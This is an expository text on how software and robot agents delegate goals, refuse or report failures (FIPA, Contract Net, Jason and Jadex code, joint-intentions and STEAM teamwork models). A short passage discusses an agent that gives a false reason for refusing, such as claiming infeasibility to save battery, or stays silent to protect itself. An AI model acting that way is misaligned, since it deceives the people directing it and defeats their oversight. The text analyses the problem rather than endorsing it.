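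Pokahr and Braubach object that the protocol of Bergenti and colleagues is too heavy for systems that mix different kinds of agents. The protocol builds the meaning of goal delegation into the messages, whereas Pokahr and Braubach want agents to treat one another as black boxes. They also point out that it comes with no guidance on programming a BDI agent to follow it. Their own design, for the Jadex platform, turns the requester's goal into an ordinary call to a software service. A BDI agent that receives the call turns it back into a goal, while a simple web service just runs it.

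In their example, a "rich agent" whose goal is to get money asks painter agents to paint one euro at a time. A painter that is already working has no applicable plan, so its goal fails, and the platform, unlike AgentSpeak, automatically notifies the caller. If all the painters are busy, the rich agent tries again after a second. However, it is told only that the delegation did not succeed. Retrying works for a busy painter, but it would go on forever with a painter that had no plan for painting money.

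### Reasons for rejecting a directive

A refusal would be more useful if it gave a reason from a standard set. In 2015, Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, studying how robots should reject directives from people, proposed five conditions for accepting a directive: knowledge, capacity, priority, role and permissibility. A robot can state any condition that fails as its reason for refusing. The table applies the five conditions to the firefighter.

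| Condition | What the robot checks | A reason it could give | What the commander could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Whether it knows how to do the task | It has no plan for taking a post | Reword the order or send a plan |
| Capacity | Whether it is physically able to | It cannot climb stairs | Send another robot |
| Priority | Whether it can do the task now, given its other goals | It is carrying a trapped person | Wait, or choose a robot with less urgent work |
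| Role | Whether its role obliges it to do this for the requester | It takes orders from a different commander | Ask that commander to give the order |
| Permissibility | Whether the task would break a rule | The only route crosses a forbidden area | Change the task or seek an exemption |

These reasons distinguish cases that FIPA's *refuse* groups together. Knowledge and capacity concern what the robot can do, while role and permissibility concern what it should do, even if it is able to reach the post. Priority is an intermediate case, since a busy robot could usually stop what it is doing.

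Smith's replies cover only part of the list. NO TEMPLATE means the agent lacks knowledge, INELIGIBLE often means it lacks capacity, and BUSY and LOW RANKING concern priority. The Contract Net has no standard reply for refusing on grounds of role or permissibility, probably because Smith designed it for programs that were solving a problem together and could all act as managers. A commander that gives orders across organisations would need replies for both.

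A robot should report every condition it knows has failed. Suppose the firefighter has no plan for the south post and no permission to go there. If it reports only the missing plan, the commander may send it a plan and then receive a second refusal. The commander could have sent another robot in the meantime.

### Whether anyone can check a reply

Suppose the firefighter robot refuses the south post to save its battery, but tells the commander that taking the post is infeasible. By FIPA's definition, the refusal is insincere because the robot does not believe what it tells the commander. But the commander cannot see the robot's beliefs, so it cannot show that the robot broke the rules.

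Munindar Singh and Michael Wooldridge both made this objection in 1998, when FIPA was still developing its language. Singh argued that a communication standard needs a public meaning that an outside observer can test, whereas beliefs and intentions are private. Wooldridge treated it as a problem of program verification. Checking that an agent obeys the definitions would require a systematic way to work out what a program believes and intends, and FIPA did not supply one.

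FIPA accepts much of this. Its 2002 library states that FIPA has not solved the problem of testing whether an agent conforms to the formal model. The library also allows an agent's intentions to exist only implicitly, in the running state of a simple Java program, where an inspector would have trouble finding them. Labrou and colleagues likewise list what conformance means as one of the practical questions that could determine whether an agent language succeeds or fails.

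One response is to rely on trust. Under FIPA, the receiver of a message is entitled to believe that the sender believes its content, but whether the receiver believes it too depends on how far it trusts the sender to be sincere and reliable. This is reasonable for agents that deal with each other repeatedly and can compare past replies with what happened, but less helpful on first contact. FIPA also assumes that agents are sincere, and leaves out of scope cases where an agent might not want to be, such as to protect confidential information.

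A second response is to define beliefs and intentions as parts of a program, as AgentSpeak does. Anyone who can inspect the firefighter's memory can then check whether it held a belief when it sent a message. This answers Wooldridge's objection for agents written in such a language, but it helps the commander only if the robot's owner allows the inspection.

FIPA's and Jason's definitions of intention also have to match. An agent that sends FIPA's *refuse* must state that it does not intend to do what the requester asked, but by Bordini and Hübner's definition it intends the goal while its refusal plan is running. If an inspector treated FIPA's intentions and Jason's as the same, every refusal sent from such a plan would be false.

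Singh's remedy was to define messages by the public commitments they create. An agent that agrees to take the south post is then committed to doing so, whatever it privately intends, and other agents can see whether it arrives. This works well for *agree* but less well for *refuse*, because an agent that refuses doesn't commit to doing anything, although others could still hold it responsible for giving a true reason.

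How much the objection matters depends on which part of a reply the commander needs to rely on. The commander can check whether a reply arrived in time and whether a robot is at the post. It can often check the stated reason too, for example by looking at the stairs through another robot's camera. But to tell "cannot" from "will not", it needs to know what the firefighter intended, which it cannot observe, and whether the action was feasible for that robot, which it may be unable to determine. The objection is therefore weakest for robots that have one owner, no reason to mislead each other, and code an engineer can read. It is strongest for agents from different organisations, which may gain by presenting unwillingness as inability.

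## Programming the reply on both sides

A refusal helps only if the receiver has a plan that sends it and the requester has a plan that acts on it. Vieira and colleagues sketch both agents' programs in an AgentSpeak example called "feedback on goal adoption". The requester wraps the goal G in a larger goal, doAndFeedbackTo(G, A), to ask the receiver to achieve G and keep agent A informed.

The table shows their plans applied to the firefighting case, with r2 as the commander and r3 as the firefighter. Each "tell" message gives its receiver a belief tagged with the sender's name, so agreedToDo(G)[A] is a belief, learned from A, that A has agreed to do G.

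| Plan | Trigger | Context | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| nsd1 (r2) | +needDoneBy(G, A) | not delegatedTo(G, A) | Record delegatedTo(G, A); ask A to achieve doAndFeedbackTo(G, r2) |
| nsd2 (r2) | +needDoneBy(G, A) | agreedToDo(G)[A] and not finishedDoing(G)[A] | Tell A shouldHaveFinished(G) |
| nsd3 (r2) | +needDoneBy(G, A) | finishedDoing(G)[A] | Left open |
| fd (r2) | +finishedDoing(G)[A] | true | Delete delegatedTo(G, A) and agreedToDo(G)[A] |
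| dft1 (r3) | +!doAndFeedbackTo(G, A) | cntxt_1 | Tell A agreedToDo(G); achieve G; tell A finishedDoing(G) |
| dft2 (r3) | +!doAndFeedbackTo(G, A) | cntxt_2 | Tell A cannotDo(G) |

The trigger needDoneBy(G, A) is the commander's belief that it needs A to achieve G. Vieira and colleagues assume that this belief comes from perception and recurs at intervals while the need lasts. Each time it recurs, the commander has another chance to run one of its plans. It would not have this chance if it simply sent an order.

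The programmer supplies cntxt_1, the conditions under which the firefighter expects to be able to take on the goal, and cntxt_2, the conditions under which it should decline. Because G is a variable, these two plans are relevant to any goal that arrives in the wrapper, including one the firefighter's programmer never foresaw. The firefighter can therefore refuse an unfamiliar order if cntxt_1 checks whether the firefighter has a plan for G. The safest choice for cntxt_2 is the negation of cntxt_1, since a request that meets neither condition has no applicable plan. A robot whose programmer did not include plans for doAndFeedbackTo still drops the whole request silently.

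### A success and a refusal

Let g be the goal covered(south), which names no robot, so the commander can offer it to any of them. If all goes well, the exchange runs as follows.

| Step | Event | r2's beliefs about the delegation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | r2 perceives the need and runs nsd1 | delegatedTo(g, r3) |
| 2 | r3 starts dft1 and tells r2 that it agrees | delegatedTo(g, r3), agreedToDo(g)[r3] |
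| 3 | The need recurs while r3 is on its way, and r2 runs nsd2 to hurry it | No change |
| 4 | r3 finishes and tells r2 | As before, plus finishedDoing(g)[r3] |
| 5 | r2 runs fd to tidy up | finishedDoing(g)[r3] |

If r3 refuses at step 2, it runs dft2, and r2 gains the belief cannotDo(g)[r3]. The commander has no plan triggered by that belief, so nothing happens until the need recurs. The commander is then stuck, since none of its three plans applies: nsd1 fails because r2 still believes it has delegated g, nsd2 because r3 never agreed, and nsd3 because r3 never finished.

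The commander would be just as stuck if r3 had sent nothing, since delegatedTo(g, r3) would block nsd1 in the same way. The firefighter did send a refusal, but the commander's program makes no use of it. Under Bordini and Hübner's revised rules, the commander would put the event back in its event set and look for a plan again later, but it would find none until its beliefs changed.

A second gap appears if r3 agrees and g then fails. In that case, r3 never reaches the step that reports success, and it has no recovery plan, so Jason drops the intention and prints a warning on r3's console. The commander still believes that r3 has agreed and has not finished. Each time the need recurs, the commander runs nsd2 and tells r3 that it should have finished.

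Vieira and colleagues point out that this pressure has no effect unless r3 has a plan for responding to it. Even with such a plan, repeating the reminder may not help. According to Jason's documentation, sending the same "signal" message twice produces two events, whereas sending the same "tell" twice does not. A firefighter that still holds the belief shouldHaveFinished(g) from the first reminder therefore gets no event from the second.

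A smaller problem also arises after a success. If smoke drives r3 from its post and the need returns, both nsd1 and nsd3 apply, because fd has deleted delegatedTo but left finishedDoing in place. If the interpreter picks nsd1, the commander asks again while still believing the old report, and that belief stops nsd2 from running during the second job. The commander should delete old replies before asking again.

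Vieira and colleagues present these plans as simple examples. They mark omissions with dots, call nsd3 a template, and state that real applications would need further plans. But a programmer who copied the example unchanged would get a commander that handles only success.

### The missing plans

The repairs below use Jason, because they depend on its failure events. The firefighter needs one new plan:

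```
dft3  -!doAndFeedbackTo(G,A)[error(E)]
        <- .send(A, tell, failedToDo(G,E)).
```

This plan works because dft1 makes g a subgoal of doAndFeedbackTo. Unlike a goal sent directly, g therefore has another goal beneath it. If g fails and r3 has no recovery plan for it, the failure passes down to doAndFeedbackTo and triggers dft3. According to Hübner and colleagues, a subgoal with no usable plan has the same effect, so dft3 also handles the case where a robot agrees too soon and then finds no plan.

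E is Jason's label for the cause, such as "action_failed" or "no_relevant". Requiring a label in the trigger also keeps the robot from reporting a failure when the commander has withdrawn the goal. But dft3 never runs if the robot has a recovery plan for g that retries without limit, so the programmer has to cap the number of attempts.

The success report also needs fixing because dft1, as written, sends it once r3's plan for g has run, even if the south side is not covered. Hübner and colleagues recommend ending such a plan with a test of the agent's beliefs. If the programmer adds the step ?G before the final message, a robot that does not believe it has covered the south side fails the test and sends a failure report instead.

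The label on that report can mislead. According to Jason's FAQ, an agent that cannot confirm a test from its beliefs looks for a plan to answer it, and the test fails for lack of an applicable plan. So the commander might conclude that r3 had no way of covering the south side when it had tried. Jason also records which step failed, and r3 could include that in its report.

The commander needs plans for both kinds of bad news:

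```
cd    +cannotDo(G)[source(A)] : delegatedTo(G,A)
        <- -cannotDo(G)[source(A)];
           !reassign(G,A).

ff    +failedToDo(G,E)[source(A)] : delegatedTo(G,A)
        <- -failedToDo(G,E)[source(A)];
           -agreedToDo(G)[source(A)];
           !reassign(G,A).

re1   +!reassign(G,A) : candidate(G,B) & B \== A & not ruledOut(G,B)
        <- +ruledOut(G,A);
           -delegatedTo(G,A);
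           +delegatedTo(G,B);
           .send(B, achieve, doAndFeedbackTo(G,r2)).

re2   +!reassign(G,A)
        <- +ruledOut(G,A);
           -delegatedTo(G,A);
           +unfilled(G).
```

The first two plans delete the reply after reading it, so that an identical reply can trigger them again later. Then re1 offers the goal to another candidate. If there is none, re2 records that the goal is unfilled, and the commander can do the job itself or tell whoever wanted it done. Jason picks the first applicable plan by default, and re2 has no conditions, so the programmer should list it after re1.

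The programmer must also add "not ruledOut(G,A)" to the context of nsd1. Otherwise the commander would ask r3 again each time it perceived the need, and r3 would refuse. For the same reason, re1 rules r3 out before deleting delegatedTo. An agent can switch between intentions partway through a plan, and if re1 deleted delegatedTo first, nsd1 would apply until re1 ruled r3 out.

With these plans in place, the two cases that defeated the original program run like this:

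| Step | Refusal | Failure after agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | r2 asks r3 to achieve g | r2 asks r3 to achieve g |
| 2 | r3 runs dft2 and sends cannotDo(g) | r3 agrees and sets off, but go(south) fails |
| 3 | r2 runs cd | r3 runs dft3 and sends failedToDo(g, action_failed); r2 runs ff |
| 4 | r2 runs re1 and asks r4 | r2 runs re1 and asks r4 |
| r2's beliefs afterwards | ruledOut(g, r3), delegatedTo(g, r4) | ruledOut(g, r3), delegatedTo(g, r4) |

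The commander rules out a robot for good, whatever the reason it could not act. If only smoke on the stairs stopped r3, it might be able to help in five minutes. The commander could delete ruledOut after a delay when the label is "no_applicable" and keep it when the label is "no_relevant". Failure reports carry this label, but cannotDo(G) would need a second argument to give the reason.

Replies also have to pass the commander's own test of social acceptability, so a commander that accepts statements only from its superiors would discard every refusal its firefighters sent.

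### Delegation as a service call

Pokahr and Braubach make most of these plans unnecessary by having the platform return the outcome. In their design for Jadex, delegation is a service call, and the receiver has to answer with either a result or an exception, the usual way for a program to signal an error.

In their painting example, the rich agent can get a euro by painting one itself or by asking a painter. Its plan for asking names a service and the method to call, and contains no messages. The painter's programmer has published the painter's goal of getting one euro as that method. When the painter is busy, this goal fails and Jadex notifies the rich agent. Jadex can do this because it treats the request as an open call that has to return something, whereas AgentSpeak treats a request as a message it has already delivered.

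The painter therefore needs no refusal plan, so its programmer cannot forget to write one. The failure returns to the goal that prompted the call, and the calling agent can choose again among its plans for that goal. Programmers can use plan priorities to make an agent try delegating first or only as a last resort. The receiver does not have to be a BDI agent, whereas the AgentSpeak version works only with agents that understand doAndFeedbackTo and send the expected replies.

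The design loses the reason for a failure. An exception may mean that a painter is busy or unable to do the work, or that it has spoiled a half-finished euro, in which case another attempt may waste more paint. An exception can carry an explanation, but the contract between the agents does not require one, and the rich agent would ignore it and retry after a second. The caller also receives no equivalent of agreedToDo, so while it waits it cannot tell whether a painter has begun.

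An earlier Jadex design, described in Braubach and Pokahr's *Goal-Oriented Interaction Protocols*, keeps more of this information. It automates the messages of FIPA's Contract Net and leaves the programmer to supply only the decisions. When a call for proposals arrives, the platform gives the participant the goal of making a proposal. If the participant produces none, the platform sends *refuse*. If the manager accepts a proposal, the platform creates a separate goal of doing the work, and the participant ends by sending either *inform* or *failure*. The manager can distinguish an agent that never started from one that tried and failed, without either programmer writing a plan to send those messages. However, every participant has to follow the protocol, which the later design does not require.

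### Timeouts

A robot that has crashed cannot send a refusal, however well its programmer prepared it. Vieira and colleagues leave the detection of such faults to the software that runs the agents. That software can add an event to the requester's event set when it cannot reach the receiver, and the programmer can write a plan for that event. But a robot may be reachable and still not answer, for example because its own acceptability test rejected the order. For this the commander needs a time limit of its own:

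```
+!watch(G,A)
  <- .wait(agreedToDo(G)[source(A)] | not delegatedTo(G,A), 30000, _);
     !overdue(G,A).

+!overdue(G,A) : delegatedTo(G,A) & not agreedToDo(G)[source(A)]
  <- .send(A, unachieve, doAndFeedbackTo(G,r2));
     !reassign(G,A).

+!overdue(G,A).
```

If nsd1 and re1 both end with the step !watch, the commander waits up to 30 seconds for a reply from the robot it has just asked. An agreement ends the wait. A refusal also ends it, because the commander deletes delegatedTo when it reassigns the goal. If neither arrives in time, the commander withdraws the request and asks another robot. The last plan covers the cases in which a reply came in time, and does nothing.

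The withdrawal matters because a silent robot may only be slow to reply. Without it, r3 could agree after 40 seconds and arrive at the south post alongside r4. This can still happen if whatever delayed r3's reply also delays the withdrawal.

A robot can also crash after agreeing, so the commander needs a second, longer time limit for the job itself. When that limit expires, the commander reassigns the goal instead of running nsd2 again. Sending the agreement separately allows the first limit, for the reply, to be short, because deciding whether to accept usually takes much less time than crossing a burning building.

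In Jadex, a programmer can set a time limit on a service method or a whole service. According to Jadex's *Annotation Type Timeout*, the platform aborts a call that has returned no result by then. Since the call returns only once, the limit has to allow for the longest job the caller is willing to wait for. If painting a euro takes a minute, the rich agent must wait more than a minute before giving up on a painter that crashed at the start.

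### The cost of silence

*Communication in Jason*, a University of Liverpool lecture by Williams, describes a Contract Net program in which one silent agent can delay the rest. Five participants introduce themselves to a manager, which calls for bids on repairing a computer. Three make offers, one always refuses, and one never answers because it has no plan for the call.

The manager counts offers and refusals together. If the total equals the number of participants, it awards the contract at once; otherwise it waits until four seconds after the call. Because the silent participant never replies, the count stops at four out of five, and the manager always waits the full four seconds. If that participant refused instead, the manager would have the same three offers but could choose among them as soon as the fifth reply arrived. In 2016, jomifred replaced the example's separate timer and its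 plans for counting replies with a single "wait" step, which ends when all the replies are in or after four seconds.

The cost grows when a requester asks candidates one at a time, as the repaired commander does. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that each robot has a probability p = 0.25 of being able to cover the south side, independently of the others, and that the commander does not run out of robots. The average number of unable robots it asks before finding an able one is

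(1 − p) / p = 0.75 / 0.25 = 3

If robots that cannot fulfil a request stay silent and the commander waits 30 seconds for each, the commander loses 90 seconds on average. If they refuse within half a second, it loses 1.5 seconds.

Even a few silent robots can cause most of the remaining delay. If one in ten of the robots that cannot fulfil a request stays silent and the others refuse, the average loss is 3 × (0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 10.35 seconds, and the silent robots cause nine of those seconds.

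The commander could shorten the timeout to five seconds, which would cut the time lost to entirely silent robots from 90 seconds to 15. But it would then give up on any able robot that took longer than five seconds to reply, so it would have to ask more robots. It could also ask every robot at once and take the first that agrees. This avoids waiting through one timeout after another, but several robots may agree and set off before the commander can withdraw the surplus requests.

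## The duty to tell teammates that a goal is impossible

A timeout limits how long a commander waits for a silent robot, but the commander still has to wait until it expires. Another approach is to build agents that tell one another when they give up. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, developed the best-known theory behind this approach by asking what makes a group of agents a team. Drivers in a convoy are a team, but drivers in ordinary traffic are not, even though they coordinate through signs and rules.

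Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, use a convoy to show why separate intentions are not enough for acting together. Driver A agrees to lead driver B until B knows the way home. If A realises that it does not know where B lives, it has to give up the goal of leading B there, and nothing in its intention stops it from driving off without telling B. The convoy can also fail when neither driver has given up the goal. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on.

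### Persistent, weak and joint goals

The theory prevents this with three kinds of goal. In the definitions below, x and y are agents, p is the state they want to bring about, and q is their reason for wanting it. □¬p means p will never be true. MB(x, y, p) means x and y mutually believe p: both believe it, both believe that the other believes it, and so on without end. ◇ and U mean the same as in Rao and Georgeff's axioms.

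**Persistent goal**

PGOAL(x, p, q) = BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p) ∧ [GOAL(x, ◇p) U (BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p) ∨ BEL(x, ¬q))]

The agent believes that p is false and wants it to become true. It keeps wanting this until it believes that p is true, that p is impossible, or that the reason for wanting p no longer holds.

**Weak achievement goal**

WAG(x, y, p, q) = [¬BEL(x, p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p)]
∨ [BEL(x, p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(x, y, p))]
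∨ [BEL(x, □¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(x, y, □¬p))]
∨ [BEL(x, ¬q) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(x, y, ¬q))]

Either x is still pursuing p, or x has concluded that p is true, impossible or no longer needed and has the goal of making that conclusion mutually believed. The last case, about the reason q, appears in the version by Smith and Cohen, in *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language*. (This is Ira Smith, not the Smith who designed the Contract Net.)

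**Joint persistent goal**

JPG(x, y, p, q) = MB(x, y, ¬p) ∧ MB(x, y, GOAL(x, ◇p) ∧ GOAL(y, ◇p))
∧ [MB(x, y, WAG(x, y, p, q) ∧ WAG(y, x, p, q)) U (MB(x, y, p) ∨ MB(x, y, □¬p) ∨ MB(x, y, ¬q))]

The agents mutually believe that p is false and that both want it to be true. They also mutually believe that each has at least the weak goal, and this belief lasts until they mutually believe that p is true, impossible or no longer needed.

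Levesque and colleagues first tried a simpler rule, which required both agents to keep p itself as a goal until they agreed on the outcome. The rule fails as soon as one agent can privately discover that p is impossible. An agent cannot keep a goal it believes is impossible, so it would drop p before the two had agreed to do so. Allowing agents to quit whenever mutual belief lapses is no better, because any doubt about a teammate would then dissolve the team.

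### From a private discovery to a duty to tell

Suppose that x and y have a joint persistent goal, and x alone discovers that p is impossible. The duty to tell y follows in five steps:

1. In this logic an agent's goals must be consistent with its beliefs, so x can no longer have p as a goal.
2. The joint persistent goal therefore ends, because it requires both agents to want p.
3. When the agents formed the joint goal, its last clause already covered the future. It guaranteed that each would keep the weak goal until they mutually believed the outcome. As y knows nothing yet, x must still have the weak goal.
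4. Since x has stopped pursuing p, does not believe that p is true, and still believes q, only the third case of the weak goal can hold. So x has the goal of making it mutually believed that p is impossible.
5. This goal lasts until the agents reach that mutual belief, provided that x does not change its mind about p.

An agent that finds goal p impossible may stop work on it at once, but it is then committed to making sure its teammate knows, normally by sending a message.

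The theory also requires y to continue even if it suspects that x has given up. Levesque and colleagues give two reasons for this. An agent working on a hopeless goal can rely on its partner to tell it eventually, and a team whose members quit at the first suspicion would achieve very little. They compare the second point to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side's safest choice leaves both worse off.

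Smith and Cohen apply the theory to delegation, where a request followed by a confirmation creates a joint persistent goal. Once the firefighter has accepted the commander's order, it must tell the commander if it finds that it can't reach the south post, and the commander must tell the firefighter if it no longer needs the post filled. An open-minded receiver depends on this second report. If the firefighter refuses the order, the commander is no longer committed to getting the post filled by this robot.

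The theory is less help when the receiver drops a request without replying. A firefighter that never confirms has not joined a team and has no duty to report, but the commander committed itself when it sent the request. Smith and Cohen consider this commitment practical because the requester can assume that the receiver will either confirm or refuse, but their definitions do not oblige the receiver to do so. An AgentSpeak robot with no plan for the order would neither confirm nor refuse.

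### Three robots and a broken valve

Suppose r3, r4 and r5 have jointly committed to getting water to the south side. r3 is to open a valve in the basement, r4 to lay a hose, and r5 to clear debris from the hose's path. At minute 2, r3 finds that the only valve has melted shut. r4 will finish at minute 6 and r5 at minute 8, and each will then wait for water. A message takes half a minute to arrive.

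The team also agreed to give up at minute 15. Levesque and colleagues suggest that q can include a time limit like this, and without one the wait could last forever. The table shows the effort lost after r3's discovery, based on these invented times.

| What r3 does | Time lost by r4 | Time lost by r5 | Total robot-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells both robots | 0.5 working | 0.5 working | 1 |
| Tells only r4, which does not tell r5 | 0.5 working | 6 working, 7 waiting | 13.5 |
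| Tells neither | 4 working, 9 waiting | 6 working, 7 waiting | 26 |

If r3 stays silent, the team also loses 13 minutes in which it could have looked for another source of water.

If r3 tells only r4 that the goal is impossible, and r5 is left uninformed, both r3 and r4 have failed in their duty. Milind Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* requires a member of a team of any size that knows the goal is impossible to make this the mutual belief of the whole team. r4 therefore has to tell r5, even though r3 made the discovery, so r5 can learn of it from either teammate.

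The joint commitment makes r3's silence more harmful. A robot working for itself might leave when no water arrives, but r4 and r5 are not allowed to quit on suspicion alone. A team that persists without reporting, and so follows only half of the theory, can therefore do worse than one that ignores the theory.

### GRATE*

Jennings (1992), in *Joint Intentions as a Model of Multi-Agent Cooperation in Complex Dynamic Environments*, turned the theory into a working system for managing an electricity network, based on a real application in northern Spain. An earlier system, GRATE, lost coordination whenever something unexpected happened. Agents kept working on goals that one of them knew to be obsolete. When a more important task came up, they dropped requests without telling the requester, so other agents waited for results that would never come.

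The new system, GRATE*, follows Jennings's model of joint responsibility, which adds a commitment to a shared plan. An agent can therefore report that the plan has failed without implying that the goal is impossible. An agent that loses its commitment to the plan stops its part of the work, informs the others and starts replanning with them. If it loses its commitment to the goal, it stops all its related work and informs the others immediately. In the valve example, an agent would report that the plan had failed if the team could still bring water from a tank, and that the goal was impossible if the team had no other source.

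In one of Jennings's examples, three agents diagnose a fault in a power network. One analyses alarms, another identifies the area that has lost power, and the third watches for changes in the network. If the third agent finds that the fault was only transient, there is nothing left to diagnose. A programmer could write a special rule telling it to inform the other two. In GRATE*, the programmer instead specifies which events remove the reason for a joint goal, and general rules make the agent stop work and inform the team. The programmer therefore does not have to foresee every message.

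GRATE* agents also check before they agree. The organiser invites agents it believes can contribute, and each one confirms that it could do the work and that the request fits its existing commitments. An agent that cannot do its part should therefore refuse at the start, which avoids the trouble that FIPA's rules cause for an agent that agrees first and looks for a plan later.

Jennings compared teams that followed joint responsibility with agents that had only individual intentions and with selfish agents. The experiments covered five causes of failure, including unattainable goals and invalid plans, and varied how often failures occurred, how long messages took and how much processing power was available for coordination. Teams using joint responsibility stayed well coordinated even in the most unpredictable conditions, and their advantage was significant when situations were complex and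 changed quickly. The theory would predict this, since a duty to report failures is of little use when nothing fails. But the comparison tests the whole model, so it does not separate the effect of the messages from that of the shared plan.

### STEAM and the cost of a message

Telling every teammate about every change can overload a network, and in a military setting it can reveal a team's position. Agents in Tambe's system STEAM, published in 1997, therefore decide whether to send a message. The theory permits this because it requires agents to aim for mutual belief, which they can sometimes reach without a message, for example when they all see the same event.

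Let B be the benefit of ending the joint activity in a coordinated way, C_c the cost of a message, C_mt the cost of ending it in an uncoordinated way, and τ the probability that the teammates do not already know. Sending the message has an expected value of B − C_c, and staying silent has an expected value of B − τC_mt. The agent sends the message only if

τ · C_mt > C_c

In the valve example, the team loses 25 more robot-minutes if r3 stays silent than if it tells both teammates. Suppose a message uses the equivalent of one robot-minute. If τ is 0.9, the expected loss from silence is 22.5 robot-minutes, so r3 should report. If r4 and r5 are standing beside the valve and τ is only 0.02, the expected loss is 0.5, so r3 should stay silent.

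An agent may also be unsure whether the goal is really impossible. If δ is the probability that it is, and C_n is the cost of a false alarm, the agent announces the end of the activity only if

δ · τ · C_mt > C_c + (1 − δ) · C_n

Suppose that r3 thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the valve is beyond repair, and that abandoning an achievable goal would waste 40 robot-minutes. The left side is 0.3 × 0.9 × 25 = 6.75 and the right side is 1 + 0.7 × 40 = 29, so r3 should not tell the team to stop. STEAM also lets r3 warn the team that the goal is under threat. A warning brings less benefit than a correct announcement but carries no false-alarm penalty.

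A warning is often the right message for a BDI agent that finds no plan. Its teammates cannot see its plan library, so τ is close to 1. A failed lookup is weak evidence that the goal is impossible, so δ is low. Tambe uses warnings in a similar case, when an agent fails in its role but the team might still succeed without it.

STEAM also deals with agents that cannot fulfil the duty to tell because they are unable to report. In one run of Tambe's earlier helicopter simulation, a scout crashed into a hillside and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its message. STEAM lets programmers specify how a team's success depends on each member's role. If every role is necessary and one member fails, the others infer that the plan has failed and look for a substitute. If they find none, they abandon the mission together.

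Tambe tested the decision rule on simulated helicopter teams. "Balanced" teams used the full rule, "cautious" teams always communicated, and "reckless" teams sent a message only when poor coordination would do serious harm. In an attack mission with four helicopters, the balanced team succeeded under all six sets of conditions. The cautious team also succeeded but sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position under normal conditions because it did not send a necessary message.

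The cautious approach also scaled badly. With every team running on a single computer, cautious attack teams of more than six helicopters could not keep up with real time. In a separate transport mission, a reckless team did the job with only one or two messages, but it performed inappropriately when the transport helicopters arrived late.

Tambe reused all 283 of STEAM's general rules when moving from the attack mission to the transport mission. Only 38 percent carried over to simulated football, where players had trouble recognising a teammate's failure. The decision rule also depends on the quality of its inputs. STEAM used rough values (low, medium and high), and programmers supplied the costs. Each agent assumed that teammates in the same place could see whatever it saw, so an agent with better sensors could wrongly conclude that its teammates already knew what it had seen.

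### SharedPlans and the agent that cannot do its part

If r3's gripper breaks but the valve still works, the goal remains possible because another robot could open the valve. The step-by-step argument above does not apply, since r3 has not concluded that p is impossible. r3 still has a reason to tell its teammates, because it wants the water to flow and cannot make that happen alone, but this takes further reasoning.

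In the SharedPlans theory of Grosz and Kraus (1996), presented in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, each member "intends that" the group succeed, and there is no joint goal as a separate mental state. This attitude commits each member to helping with actions that may belong to others. In a full SharedPlan, the members mutually believe that they all intend this and agree on a recipe, a set of steps for the task. For each step, an individual or subgroup has a complete plan, and the others believe that those responsible can carry it out.

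When r3 can no longer open the valve, the group has only a partial SharedPlan. According to Tambe's account of the theory, the members then intend that somebody do the unassigned step, and they may volunteer, persuade others to do it or order them to do it. r3 should tell the group about its gripper if it believes this will help the group succeed, unless sending the message conflicts with an earlier commitment.

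Joint intentions theory gives agents a simple rule, which is to tell the team when the whole goal is impossible. SharedPlans theory offers more guidance when one agent cannot do its part, but that agent has to work out for itself that the others need to know. Tambe combined the two in STEAM, taking the duty to communicate from joint intentions and the treatment of unassigned tasks from SharedPlans.

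### When messages can get lost

The duty to tell lasts until the team mutually believes that the goal is impossible, and reaching mutual belief may be impossible over an unreliable channel. Suppose that r3 radios r4 that the valve has melted. r3 does not know whether the message arrived, so r4 acknowledges it. Then r4 does not know whether the acknowledgement arrived, so r3 would have to acknowledge that, and so on. Each message that arrives adds one level of belief about the other's beliefs, but mutual belief requires infinitely many levels. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses proved the corresponding result for knowledge, that agents cannot gain common knowledge by exchanging messages that might not arrive.

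Levesque and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that agents can always reach the right mutual belief. Without that assumption, an agent that followed the theory literally would never finish reporting that a goal was impossible.

In practice, programmers settle for acknowledgements and a limited number of retries. When a STEAM team starts a joint activity, its leader announces it and repeats the announcement if the team has not established the activity within a time limit. Tambe leaves the general problem of unreliable channels for future work. People also rely on acknowledgements. *Confirmations and Joint Action* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) attributes the frequent confirmations in conversations about a task to the speakers' joint intention to complete it.

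This compromise usually works well for reports of failure. r4 can stop wasting effort once it learns that the valve has melted; it does not need to know that r3 knows the report arrived. If each message has an independent 10 percent chance of getting lost, sending the report three times leaves only a 0.1 percent chance that r4 receives none of them. If an acknowledgement is lost, r3 sends the report again.

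The higher levels matter more when agents have to stop at the same moment. If r4 and r5 are holding up a beam together, r4 should let go only when it has good reason to believe that r5 has also heard that the goal is impossible and is ready to let go. Even in this case, the robots can set an acceptable level of risk instead of waiting for certainty.

### Teams that do not share aims or an architecture

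Joint intentions also require a high degree of trust. By Levesque and colleagues' definition, two agents have no joint commitment if one doubts the other's goals, or even believes that the other thinks it has such doubts. Smith and Cohen further assume that agents are sincere, meaning that they do not want others to believe anything false. The theory therefore describes what a trustworthy partner would do, but does not help an agent to recognise one.

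Pokahr and Braubach want agents to treat one another as black boxes, so they also object to models of teamwork like this one. They add that sharing knowledge about a goal's progress makes agents more dependent on one another and requires more communication than delegating a goal and receiving a result. A web service that takes over a task may also have no goals or beliefs in the sense these models require. STEAM illustrates the difficulty, because Tambe had to change how the agents represented goals and plans. He cites Grosz's view that teamwork "must be designed in from the start".

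The objection is weaker if programmers treat the theory as a specification of behaviour, as Smith and Cohen recommend. An agent does not have to reason with the formulas to follow the rule to tell its teammates when it stops. Jennings likewise leaves open whether agents exchange messages or use a shared data store, and whether they are benevolent or autonomous. A simple web service could satisfy the rule by returning an error whenever it abandons a task.

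Separating the rule from the mental states allows agents with different architectures to follow it, but does not ensure that agents with different aims will. Robots with one owner can follow the rule because their programmers built it in. An agent that serves another organisation may save time or protect its reputation by staying silent, so it needs its own reason to report that a goal is impossible, such as a penalty for abandoning a task without notice.

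## Backing out of an agreement and the effect on trust

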